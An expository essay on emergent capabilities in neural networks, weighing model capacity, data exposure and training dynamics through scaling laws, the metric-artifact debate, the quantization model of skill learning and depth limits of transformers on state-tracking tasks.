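# Why Capabilities Emerge in Neural Networks: Model Capacity, Data Exposure or Training Dynamics

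## Emergent capabilities and three explanations for them

A capability of a neural network is emergent when performance is near chance below some model size or training time and clearly above chance beyond that point. The best-known cases come from large language models. In one family of models from 2020, for instance, the mid-sized models almost always failed to add three-digit numbers, while the largest mostly succeeded. Researchers still disagree about why such capabilities appear when they do. One explanation is that a model has to be large enough. Another is that the relevant pattern has to appear often enough in its training data. A third is that the model has to undergo some internal change during training, which may happen early, late or never.

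### How a language model learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights, which start out random. A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss on one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.05. The average loss over a large body of text is the pretraining loss, and lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the pretraining loss. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should use perplexity to compare their progress.

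Training works by gradient descent. The training program takes a batch of examples, computes how a small change to each weight would alter the loss on that batch, and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss. It then repeats this with the next batch, often for more than a hundred thousand steps. All tasks share the same weights, so updates for one task can undo or disturb what the model had learned for another. This is called gradient interference. The model gets one exposure to a fact, pattern or task each time an example containing it appears in training. A data source's mixing ratio is its share of the training data. The random seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights and, in some studies, the order of its data.

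Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a small feed-forward network. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes a set of weights over the earlier tokens, called its attention pattern, and combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Depth is the number of layers, and width is roughly the size of each layer, including the number of heads. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, so depth limits how many sequential steps the model can carry out before producing a token.

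As models grow, pretraining loss falls along a smooth curve known as a scaling law. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, give the usual form:

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and L₀ is the loss that no model can get below. A, B and the two exponents come from fitting the curve to training runs. In the fit that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 with DeepMind's Chinchilla model, α is about 0.34 and β about 0.28. With that α, making a model ten times larger cuts the size term to about 46 percent of its former value, whatever the model's starting size.

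The curve describes a single training recipe, and recipes improve over time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's successive models on a fixed sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This acceleration over calendar time is compatible with loss falling smoothly as model size increases within any one recipe. Emergence is puzzling because some individual skills seem to improve abruptly while the average loss falls smoothly.

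### Emergence across model sizes and within one run

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the term its present sense. It defines an ability as emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. That definition alone would also cover a skill that improves slowly with size. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, points out that the paper describes emergence as sudden and unpredictable outside this definition. In its account, performance stays near random up to a threshold of scale and then rises well above random, and extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

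One example is an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. The test covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters (about 2 × 10²² training operations). Google's LaMDA models jumped at 68 billion parameters (10²³ operations). For three-digit addition alone, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites accuracies of 1 percent at 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion.

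The thresholds in the two families differ by a factor of five, so it is hard to believe that the task itself sets the parameter count required. Wei and colleagues report a sharper mismatch. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, although both had used more training compute. Better data or a different way of splitting numbers into tokens may explain PaLM's advantage, but the cause is unknown because testing every difference between the models would have cost too much.

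Several things also change at once along curves like these. In most model families of the time, parameters and training compute grew roughly in proportion, and many families used the same number of training examples at every size. Small and large models in such a family saw any given fact equally often, so exposure alone cannot explain the difference between them. Exposure and size together could explain it if larger models need fewer examples to learn the same fact.

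Wei and colleagues offered several tentative explanations. A reasoning problem that takes *l* sequential steps might require a network with at least on the order of *l* layers. Questions about the world might require enough parameters to hold the knowledge in compressed form, and enough training to memorize it. Some jumps might come from scoring rules that give no credit for partly correct answers. They also cited earlier work in which models learned a syntactic rule once its frequency in the training data passed a threshold, with model size and compute held constant, so size was evidently not the only variable that could produce a jump.

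These comparisons are between finished models of different sizes, but capabilities also appear abruptly within a single training run. Such jumps can make it look as if there is a size threshold where none exists. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed ten runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Pythia is a family of models with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved throughout training. On a test of repeating a string from earlier in the text, the probability of the right token stayed very small and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The timing varied with the random seed, and the jump came earlier on average in larger models. Some of the smaller models had still not learned the task when training ended at step 143,000, whereas all ten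 runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million had.

Suppose a large model learns a skill at step 100,000 and a small one would learn it at step 200,000. A comparison at step 143,000 would suggest that the skill requires a minimum model size, even though the small model only needs more training. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) note in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that scaling curves usually plot a single training run at each size, and such a curve cannot show whether a model needs more training or is too small to learn the skill.

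### Do all-or-nothing metrics create the jumps?

A prior question is whether anything inside the models changes abruptly. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the sharpness usually comes from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose an answer has *k* tokens, the scoring rule requires all of them to be right, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*. If we treat the tokens as independent, which is a good enough approximation here, exact-match accuracy is about *p* to the power *k*. As per-token loss falls smoothly, *p* rises smoothly, but *p* to the power *k* stays near zero for a long while before it climbs.

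For an answer of ten tokens the numbers are these:

| Per-token accuracy | Per-token loss | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

A model in the top row already gets half its tokens right but scores almost zero on exact match. Small test sets make this worse, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.001 will score exactly zero on 100 questions about nine times in ten and look wholly incapable. Multiple-choice tests distort scores in a different way. An answer counts as correct once the correct option has the highest probability, so a slight shift in probability can change the score on a question from zero to one. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares this to an athlete whose jump height grows steadily with practice, while the chance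 of clearing a one-meter hurdle goes from almost none to almost certain.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, roughly the number of wrong tokens, performance improved steadily with model size instead of jumping. When they kept exact match and added test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also reviewed the emergent abilities others had catalogued on BIG-Bench and found that more than 92 percent appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade.

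The formula also fits the three-digit addition figures above fairly well. If per-token loss falls as a power of model size, then so does the negative logarithm of exact-match accuracy, whatever the length of the answer. The scores of 1 percent at 6 billion parameters and 8 percent at 13 billion imply an exponent of about 0.78, which predicts a score of 72 percent at 175 billion. The actual score was 80 percent. Two rounded data points are weak evidence, since rounding alone moves the prediction between about 60 and 83 percent. Still, the increase from 8 to 80 percent is about what one would expect if the underlying trend continued without a break.

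Critics object to the substitute metric. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) gives the example of 10 + 11 = 21. The answers 22 and 11 are each one digit off, so edit distance rates them equally, though 22 is much closer. Berti and colleagues make the same complaint using an answer that has one wrong token and is off by 7,000. This limited criticism seems right, since a smooth curve under a measure that ignores place value is weak evidence of smooth progress in arithmetic. They also object that accuracy still climbs from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent in the replotted data. That is true, but the formula predicts this kind of climb.

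Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper, replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He writes that exact match is often what people want. For example, the answer to 15 + 23 should be 38, and partial credit for 37 isn't useful. He adds that performance on some tasks jumps even under softer scoring. On transliteration into the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss itself has a large kink. He also writes that he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures could forecast exact-match scores. CSET raises a similar doubt, noting that the alternative metrics came only after the jumps were known.

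So the objection probably applies to some reported jumps but not others. Where it applies, the improvement is gradual, but its cause is still unexplained. Model size, data exposure or a change in training could have raised per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.95.

To survive the objection, a finding would have to show the jump on a continuous measure suited to the task, such as the probability of the correct answer, with enough test items to measure weak models properly. If repeated runs of the same size on the same data fall into two separate clusters on a continuous measure, a smooth trend in size can't explain the result, however it is rescaled. Experimenters might also find an internal component that forms at the moment of the jump, and show that inserting it early makes the capability appear sooner. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends two further checks: changing the prompt,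 and splitting the test into easy and hard parts, since pooling them can create an apparent threshold. Jumps or clusters on continuous measures appear in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), and the work of Zhao and colleagues on random seeds.

### The three explanations

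The capacity explanation holds that below some size a model will not acquire the capability, however long it trains on the same mixture of data. Huang and colleagues propose a criterion that compares the loss a large model reaches on a limited budget with the loss a smaller model would reach on unlimited data. If the smaller model's loss would be lower, it was undertrained, and they call the gap "learnable via data scaling". If its loss would remain higher, they call the gap "learnable via model scaling", and only this result supports a minimum size. The criterion concerns total loss, so by itself it does not identify which skill the smaller model lacks. Huang and colleagues also concede that power laws may not hold out to infinite data.

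"Capacity" needs splitting up, because authors use the word for different things:

- The **expressive limit** is the bound on which computations a network can carry out at all, whatever its weights. The conjecture that *l* reasoning steps require on the order of *l* layers is a claim of this type.
- The **storage limit** is the bound on how much information the weights can hold, measured in bits. A model with 70 million parameters of 16 bits each cannot hold more than 1.12 billion bits, and in practice it will hold less.
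- **Capacity allocation** is how training divides a model's limited capacity among the things in its data.

Allocation is the least obvious of these and perhaps the most important. Gu and colleagues compare a well-trained model to someone packing a knapsack. Each unit of capacity goes where it lowers the average loss the most, and learning a fact that rarely appears in the data lowers it very little. Below a certain mixing ratio or model size, common web text lowers the loss more per unit of capacity, so the model learns almost nothing from the rare source. Above that threshold, the model can learn most of the rare source at once. A storage limit alone would not explain such an abrupt change, because when models train only on dense factual material, the amount they retain grows in proportion to their size. Huang and colleagues likewise report that small models failed at tasks their networks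 could have expressed, because frequent or simple tasks had taken up the neurons.

According to the exposure explanation, a model learns a fact or skill only once its number of exposures to it passes a threshold. In the pure form of this explanation, only the count matters, so a thousand exposures should have the same effect whether they make up a tenth of the training data or a millionth. Many people who say that a model "hasn't seen enough" of something mean that its share of the data is too small, which is closer to a claim about allocation.

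According to the training-dynamics explanation, a model that is large enough and has seen enough data can still fail because gradient descent has not yet found the solution. Performance stays on a plateau, barely changing, until some internal component forms. For Baherwani and colleagues, that component is an attention pattern that picks out the few earlier tokens that matter. The length of the plateau can depend on the starting weights, the order of the data, and whether updates for other tasks keep erasing partial progress. Zhao and colleagues combine this view with a modest version of the capacity explanation, in which a minimum size exists but may be well below the size at which most runs succeed.

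### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes one thing at a time. The last column of the table covers fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

| What holds the model back | (a) More exposures, same size | (b) Larger model, same data | (c) New seed, data order or spacing only | (d) Fine-tuning a model that fails |
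|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive limit | No gain at any number | Success becomes possible past a minimum depth or width | Every run fails below the limit | Fails |
| Storage limit | Once the store is full, new facts displace old ones | Stored facts grow roughly in proportion to size | The choice of facts may change, the total does not | Works for some facts, at the cost of others |
| Capacity allocation | Sudden success past a threshold mixing ratio; little gain from longer training at the old ratio | Sudden success past a threshold size, which is lower at higher mixing ratios | Little change, except close to the threshold | Works, because the new data change what is worth storing |
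| Exposure threshold | Success past a fixed number, whatever the mixing ratio | No change, unless larger models need fewer exposures | Little change | Works once it supplies the missing exposures |
| Training dynamics | More time for the change to occur, at a point that varies | Earlier and more frequent success, without a sharp minimum | The same size and data give both failures and successes | Often works quickly, if it shortens the plateau or removes interference |

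Most reports of emergence rest on the experiment in column (b), which is the least useful for telling the explanations apart. Every explanation in the table except the pure exposure threshold predicts that larger models will do better, and the exposure threshold also predicts this if larger models need fewer examples.

Column (a) is more informative, provided we know how the extra exposures arose. Longer training on the same mixture raises the number of exposures but not their share of the data, while a higher mixing ratio raises both. If a higher ratio works where longer training fails, that is evidence against a pure exposure threshold and for allocation.

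Variation across seeds is characteristic of training dynamics, but limited capacity could also cause it near an allocation threshold. Zhao and colleagues suggest that in small models capabilities compete for capacity, and that the starting weights and data order influence which of them get it. The expressive limit is easier to rule out, because a single successful run shows that a network of that size can carry out the computation, even if many other runs fail.

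Successful fine-tuning rules it out in the same way, at least for the examples on which the experimenter tested the result. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence, because fine-tuning is itself gradient descent and can get stuck on a plateau.

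## A model in which size, data and training time all produce sudden gains

In one theory, model size, data and training time can each produce the same kind of sudden gain. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that average loss can fall smoothly with scale, even though particular skills appear abruptly, because the smooth curve is the sum of a great many small jumps.

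### Discrete skills and smooth average loss

The theory treats what a network knows as a list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which Michaud and colleagues call quanta. Retrieving a fact might be one quantum, and continuing a numbered list another. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, with nothing in between. Networks learn the most useful quanta first, and the useful ones are those that help with the most predictions. Finally, the frequency of use follows a power law. If *k* is a skill's rank, with the most common skill ranked 1, the share of predictions it helps with is

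p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

The Riemann zeta function, ζ, serves only to make the shares add up to 1. With α = 0.4, the most common skill helps with 32 percent of predictions, the tenth with about 1.3 percent, and the hundredth with about 0.05 percent.

Suppose each prediction depends on exactly one skill, and that learning the skill lowers the loss on those predictions from *b* to *a*. A network that has learned the first *n* skills then has an average loss of *a*, plus (*b* − *a*) times the combined share of all the skills it lacks. Replacing that sum with an integral gives

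L_n ≈ a + (b − a) · n^−α / (α · ζ(α+1))

So the excess loss shrinks as a power of the number of skills learned, which is the form of a scaling law. With α = 0.4 and 100 skills learned, about 13 percent of the original excess remains. Learning the hundredth skill removed only 0.05 percent of the original excess, too little to notice on a graph of average loss. But on the one prediction in 2,000 that needs that skill, the loss fell from *b* to *a*.

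### Three limits on what a network learns

What determines *n*? Michaud and colleagues propose three limits.

If every skill takes up *C* parameters, a network with *N* parameters has room for about N/C skills. If a network needs τ examples of a skill to learn it, it will learn skill *k* once the size of the training set, *D*, reaches τ/p_k. The number of training steps also limits which skills the network learns. A rare skill contributes little to each update, so the steps needed to learn it should be proportional to 1/p_k. If the most common skill takes *T* steps, skill *k* takes T · k^(α+1).

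Here is what these rules give for α = 0.4, C = 1,000, τ = 1,000 and T = 100. The constants are arbitrary.

| Skill's rank | Parameters needed | Examples needed | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 78,000 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 2 million | 63,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 49 million | 1.6 million |

A network learns a skill only when it has enough of all three resources, so the jump occurs when the last of them becomes sufficient. Imagine a family of models trained on 10 examples per parameter, with more training steps than they need. Skill 100 appears at about 196,000 parameters, where the training set reaches the required 2 million examples. Someone who plotted accuracy against model size might conclude that the skill needs 196,000 parameters, when 100,000 would be enough with more data. In a second family, trained on 40 examples per parameter, the jump comes at 100,000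 parameters, and the smaller models fail because of their size. The two curves have the same shape, so the jump alone is not enough to tell whether size or data caused it.

The parameter limit combines a limit on storage with a rule for which skills get the space. A network with 50,000 parameters has room for any 50 skills, and it lacks skill 100 only because more common skills fill the space. If skill 100 were a little under three times as frequent, it would rank among the top 50 and the same network would learn it. This is the simplest form of the threshold mixing ratio that Gu and colleagues describe.

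The data and training-time limits are hard to tell apart when training passes through the data only once. If the number of steps needed to learn a skill is proportional to 1/p, where p is the skill's frequency, then every skill needs the same number of exposures, and a limit set by the speed of gradient descent looks exactly like an exposure threshold. Repeating the data distinguishes the two limits, because τ counts only distinct examples while the step limit counts every update. Enlarging the batches also distinguishes them, because it adds exposures without adding steps.

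### Five hundred parity tasks

Michaud and colleagues built a dataset that satisfies their assumptions. In each of its 500 subtasks, the network must compute the parity of three particular bits out of 100, which is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has to learn which three bits matter. Finding only two of them doesn't help, because the third bit alone can flip the answer. Extra input bits indicate which subtask applies. The frequencies of the subtasks follow the power law with α = 0.4, so in a batch of 20,000 examples the most common subtask appears about 6,900 times and the rarest about once.

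They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons for 200,000 steps. To study size and training time, they drew fresh examples throughout. To study data, they used a network wide enough that its size did not limit performance, and trained it on sets ranging from 10,000 to 5 million examples. Average loss fell roughly as a power law in size, data and training time, but individual subtasks improved suddenly. Networks failed at each subtask below a rough size or amount of data and succeeded above it, and within a run the loss on a subtask stayed flat before dropping. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency.

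This confirms that one task can show a sudden gain with each of model size, data and training time. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the experimenters built the separate skills and their power-law frequencies into the data. It doesn't establish whether models also learn more frequent skills first in real pretraining.

The time to learn a subtask was proportional to p^−0.81, not the predicted p^−1, so a subtask ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long to learn but needed about a third fewer exposures. The results for size were noisier than those for data, possibly because the starting weights influenced which subtasks a small network learned. The exponent for size also differed somewhat from the predicted α. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a larger network may make optimization easier as well as adding capacity. If so, an experiment that varies only size doesn't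 isolate the effect of capacity.

### The same analysis on language models

Michaud and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens with natural text by measuring the loss of Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens. The models had from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the parameters that encode the vocabulary. Average loss followed a power law with exponent 0.083 across the six smaller models, but the largest did not fit the trend.

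On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics and call the first kind monogenic, meaning that the prediction depends on a single skill, and the second polygenic, meaning that it depends on several. A benchmark would show a sharp jump if its questions depend on one skill or on several of similar frequency, and gradual progress if they depend on skills whose frequencies differ widely.

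The data are consistent with this reading but don't require it. A theory of discrete skills can explain any smooth curve as the combined effect of many skills. Michaud and colleagues admit that it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth at every level, and they describe the idea that everything models learn is discrete as "probably our riskiest assumption". They also had only one run per model size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

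They also looked for the skills directly by grouping 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently. Tokens went into the same group if they produced similar gradients, on the assumption that such predictions use the same parts of the network. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Group size fell with rank at an exponent of about −1.24, close to the −1.08 that the theory predicts from the scaling law. This agreement is weak evidence for the theory, because the same method returned about −1.1 on the parity data, where the true exponent was −1.4.

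*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on how the limits combine. Xu and colleagues trained language models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of text between 100 million and 400 million tokens, making repeated passes. The penalty for having less text grew with model size. The usual scaling law cannot produce this pattern, because its data term does not depend on the number of parameters. A strict version of the quantization model, in which only the scarcest resource matters, correctly predicts that the penalty grows with size, because extra text does not help a model with no room for more skills. But a formula with a soft bottleneck, in which one limit gives way gradually to the other, fit the results better. So there is probably a range of model sizes in which more parameters and more data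 would each help, and in that range it makes little sense to ask which of the two was missing.

### How long does a rare skill take to learn?

In the quantization model, the rule that learning time is proportional to 1/p is an assumption. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived it from gradient descent in a simplified network. Their model has a ready-made function for each parity task and only needs to learn how strongly to use it. That strength is the product of two weights, which stand for two layers of a network. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight, so when both start out tiny, neither moves much at first, and then each speeds up the other. As a fraction of its final value, the strength of skill *k* at time *t* is

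1 / (1 + c · e^(−2ηS·p_k·t))

where η is the learning rate, S is the size of the target output, and *c* is a large number that depends on the starting weights. The strength reaches one half at t = ln(c) / (2ηS·p_k). A skill ten times rarer therefore has the same S-shaped curve, stretched out tenfold.

A real network has to learn the parity functions itself. Nam and colleagues accounted for this by adding one constant each for time, data and size, which they fitted to a network trained on a single skill. The fit implied that the network needed about 800 examples and four hidden neurons per skill. They used the same constants to predict when each of five skills would appear in networks trained on all five, with α = 0.6. At those frequencies, a training set needs about 1,350 examples to include 800 of the most common skill, and about 17,700 to include 800 of the rarest. The predictions matched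 the networks well. In a transformer trained on the same kind of task, the time at which each skill appeared also followed the 1/p rule.

It is a little surprising that a model with no interaction between skills works at all. In *Position*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) suggest that it works because skills of very different frequency develop at such different times that they hardly interfere. But with far fewer than 800 examples of a skill, real networks learned less of it than the model predicted, which made the jump sharper. The results for size varied a lot between runs, because some networks used their few neurons for a rarer skill and missed a more common one.

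Most of those experiments used plain gradient descent. Developers of language models generally use Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients, and there is good reason to doubt that the 1/p rule holds for Adam. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Adam to train a small network on two parity tasks, one a tenth as frequent as the other. Under the 1/p rule, the rarer task would take ten times as long to learn. It took about twice as long, and the network made rapid progress on it only after it had finished learning the common task, which they call the Domino effect.

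Their explanation is easiest to follow for sign descent, a simpler relative of Adam that moves every weight by the same fixed amount and uses the gradient only to decide the direction. Until the network learns the common task, that task's gradient is much larger and determines the direction for nearly every weight, so the rare task makes almost no progress. Once the common task is learned, its gradient shrinks and the rare task's gradient sets the directions. The weights then move at full speed, however small that gradient is. In plain gradient descent the two updates add, and each task is learned at its own pace. Liu and colleagues simulated an abstract network in which each skill is a direction in the space of weights. As the second skill became rarer, the ratio of learning times grew in proportion to the imbalance under plain gradient descent but leveled off at 2 under sign descent, with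 Adam in between. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) describes a related weakness of plain gradient descent in a linear model that predicts each token from the one before.

The Domino model is the limiting case of this. Skills are learned strictly one after another, each taking the same time, so skill *k* is complete after *k* times as long as the first. In the case above, skill 100 would be complete after 10,000 steps instead of 63,000. The exponent of 0.81 that Michaud and colleagues measured, also with Adam, would give about 18,500. The figure of 10,000 is only a rough estimate, because the limit assumes that each skill is far more common than the next, which isn't true of a power law this shallow.

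The Chinchilla fit can't show which rule real scaling curves follow, because its data exponent changes too much on reanalysis. If α is 0.34, the fit's exponent for model size, then the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.25 and the Domino model predicts 0.34. The original fit gave 0.28, but Liu and colleagues point to a later refit of the same data that gave 0.37. When they reran the 500-task parity experiment with several settings of Adam, the settings that performed best gave exponents between the two predictions.

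In the two-task experiment, the network needed about a fifth as many exposures to learn the rare task as to learn the common one. This matters for the exposure explanation because the number of exposures a skill needs probably depends on the optimizer and on what else in the data is competing for updates, as well as on the skill itself.

### Sudden changes hidden under a smooth loss curve

*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in at least one setting, a smooth loss curve can hide sudden gains. The paper studies a two-layer network learning to imitate another whose neurons differ in importance. The learner picks up each neuron's contribution abruptly, at its own time, but with many such neurons the total loss follows a smooth power law.

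Finding hidden jumps in a trained transformer is harder, because nobody knows in advance what its skills are. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) separates the jumps by tracking the loss on each token and splitting every change in that loss into parts caused by the weights moving in particular directions. It then clusters tokens whose loss falls at the same time along the same direction. Each cluster may correspond to a skill.

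They tested this on a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers, recording the loss on 5,000 output tokens every 20 steps. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but could not pick out the sums that involve carrying a 1. At best, 51 percent of the tokens in a cluster involved a carry, roughly the rate for random sums. With the loss split by direction, the best cluster reached 97 percent. The average loss had flattened by step 1,000, and 36 percent of the direction-based clusters had their breakthrough after that point, compared with none of those based on ordinary loss. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method found clusters for grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

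The carrying result is convincing evidence that the network learned something the loss curve does not show. I would put less weight on the count of breakthroughs, 

because the definition marks the step at which a curve accelerates most, without requiring the acceleration to be large. A fairly gradual improvement late in training would count too. Both models were also very small.

The quantization model treats skills as independent, a weakness that Michaud and colleagues acknowledge and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also criticizes. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat try to fix this in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026). In their version, the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency, and its difficulty depends on what the network has already learned. For instance, computing an eighth power is hard from scratch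 but easy for a network that can already square a number, because it only has to square the result twice more.

One experiment used 64 parity tasks of equal difficulty, with frequencies proportional to 1/rank. Loss on individual tasks fell sharply at different times, and the drop in the weighted average was 22.6 times broader than the drop on the median task. The network tended to learn more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. In four further runs with new starting weights or a new assignment of frequencies, the correlation ranged from −0.77 to −0.63, so frequency explains much of the order but not all of it. In a separate hierarchy of 60 functions, learning time was proportional to p^−0.98, almost exactly the 1/p rule. Michaud and colleagues measured 0.81 instead of 0.98, which suggests that no single exponent holds across tasks and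 training setups.

Another experiment used polygenic tasks that each combined two parities with a NAND operation, which outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1. A network that can compute only one of the parities can determine the output when that parity is 0, which is half the time. Otherwise, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the network's average loss should be half a bit. In the run that Minniti and colleagues describe, the network learned one parity by step 750, and its loss then stayed near half a bit for more than 10,000 steps, until it learned the other. If a task had many components instead of two, the separate drops in loss would be hard to distinguish from a smooth decline.

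The data mixture also changed the order in which the network learned functions. When Minniti and colleagues sampled composite functions about as often as the simpler functions they build on, the network learned the simpler one first in all 96 cases. When they sampled the composite functions five times as often, the network learned the composite first in 73 of 96. A network therefore does not always need to learn the simpler functions first, and may find a more direct solution to the composite if the training data include it often enough.

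Minniti and colleagues also reproduced the predicted scaling laws, with errors of 1 to 6 percent in the exponents for size and 10 to 27 percent in those for data. They caution that a scaling curve alone cannot establish the mechanism behind it. Their test closest to ordinary language used a three-layer transformer that learned to write numbers as English words from 300 examples. They described its training as learning 13 separate units, most of them at distinct times between steps 250 and 1,500. These discrete units left out a substantial part of what the transformer learned. A description that allows each unit only to be on or off for a given prediction accounted for 45 to 53 percent of the variation in how training helped individual predictions, compared with 75 to 79 percent for an unrestricted description with the same number of components.

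## What a network of a given size can represent and store

The quantization model makes the simplifying assumption that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. Other researchers have studied the expressive and storage limits directly, and their work provides the strongest support for the capacity explanation.

### Tasks that defeat a fixed number of layers

Working out where five cups in a row end up after a long list of swaps requires keeping track of their arrangement as the swaps accumulate. Researchers call this kind of task state tracking. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives a similar task in code, in which a program sets five variables to different numbers and then reassigns them to one another line after line. The model must predict one variable's final value.

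A transformer could apply one swap per layer, but a long list would have more swaps than the model has layers. A single attention head can't apply all the swaps either, because it averages information from many tokens, and an average does not preserve the order of the swaps.

In formal terms, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only what logic circuits in the class TC⁰ can. These circuits also have a fixed depth, but their number of gates can grow as a polynomial in the input length, and some gates can check whether a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. The cup-swapping task is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits get deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. If a fixed-depth transformer could solve the task at every length, the two classes would be the same. Complexity theorists conjecture that they differ, in which case no such transformer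 exists. Similar reasoning rules out graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a network of points and links contains a path from one given point to another, and long chains of logical inference have the same structure.

This result is strong because it holds for any weights, and therefore for any training data. But it concerns inputs of unlimited length. Every fixed-depth transformer must fail beyond some length, which the proof does not specify. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) cites several cases of shallow models that learned clever solutions to state tracking when trained on inputs of a fixed length.

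### How depth must grow with input length

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer can solve both problems if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. For state tracking, the trick is to combine the swaps in pairs. The first round merges swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement, and at the same time merges 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on. The next round merges pairs of those results, so *n* swaps take about log₂ n rounds. In their construction each round takes four layers, and the remaining work takes five:

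layers needed = 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The same formula covers every regular language, which is any set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognize. For graph connectivity, the network checks in each round whether any midpoint joins two paths it has already found, which doubles the length of the paths it can detect. A graph with *n* points (vertices) takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers.

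From these formulas, Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers, the depth of some models with about 7 billion parameters, can handle strings up to length 107 and graphs with up to 128 vertices. With 80 layers, the limits are 440,000 and 2.1 billion. But the figure of 107 ignores the rounding. A string of that length takes seven rounds, which need 33 layers, so 32 layers are enough only up to length 64. The figure of 128 vertices is correct, but the construction also uses n³ blank tokens as working space, about 2.1 million for 128 vertices.

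Extra width helps much less. If depth is fixed and width grows only as a polynomial in *n*, the transformer can still compute only functions in TC⁰. Under the same conjecture, width would have to grow faster than any polynomial.

Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on the cup-swapping task, restricted to the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. For each network, they recorded the furthest position in a sequence at which it was still at least 95 percent accurate. In networks of width 512 with 6 to 24 layers, the depth required for length *n* was about 4.8 log₂ *n* − 15.8, so each doubling of the length took 4.8 more layers, compared with 4 in the construction. In six-layer networks, each doubling of the width increased the length they could handle by only about seven tokens. By these fits, a sequence of 100 tokens requires 16 layers at width 512. A six-layer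 network would need a width of about 840,000, if the trend held that far beyond 1,024, the largest width they tried.

This is good evidence that an expressive limit can set the threshold in trained networks as well as in theory. However, the theory and the experiments agree only on the rate of growth. With 24 layers, the construction guarantees only 16 tokens, whereas the fit to the trained networks gives about 310. A 32-layer network can therefore certainly handle the lengths given for it, and its true maximum may be much higher. The theory doesn't give a minimum depth for any particular length.

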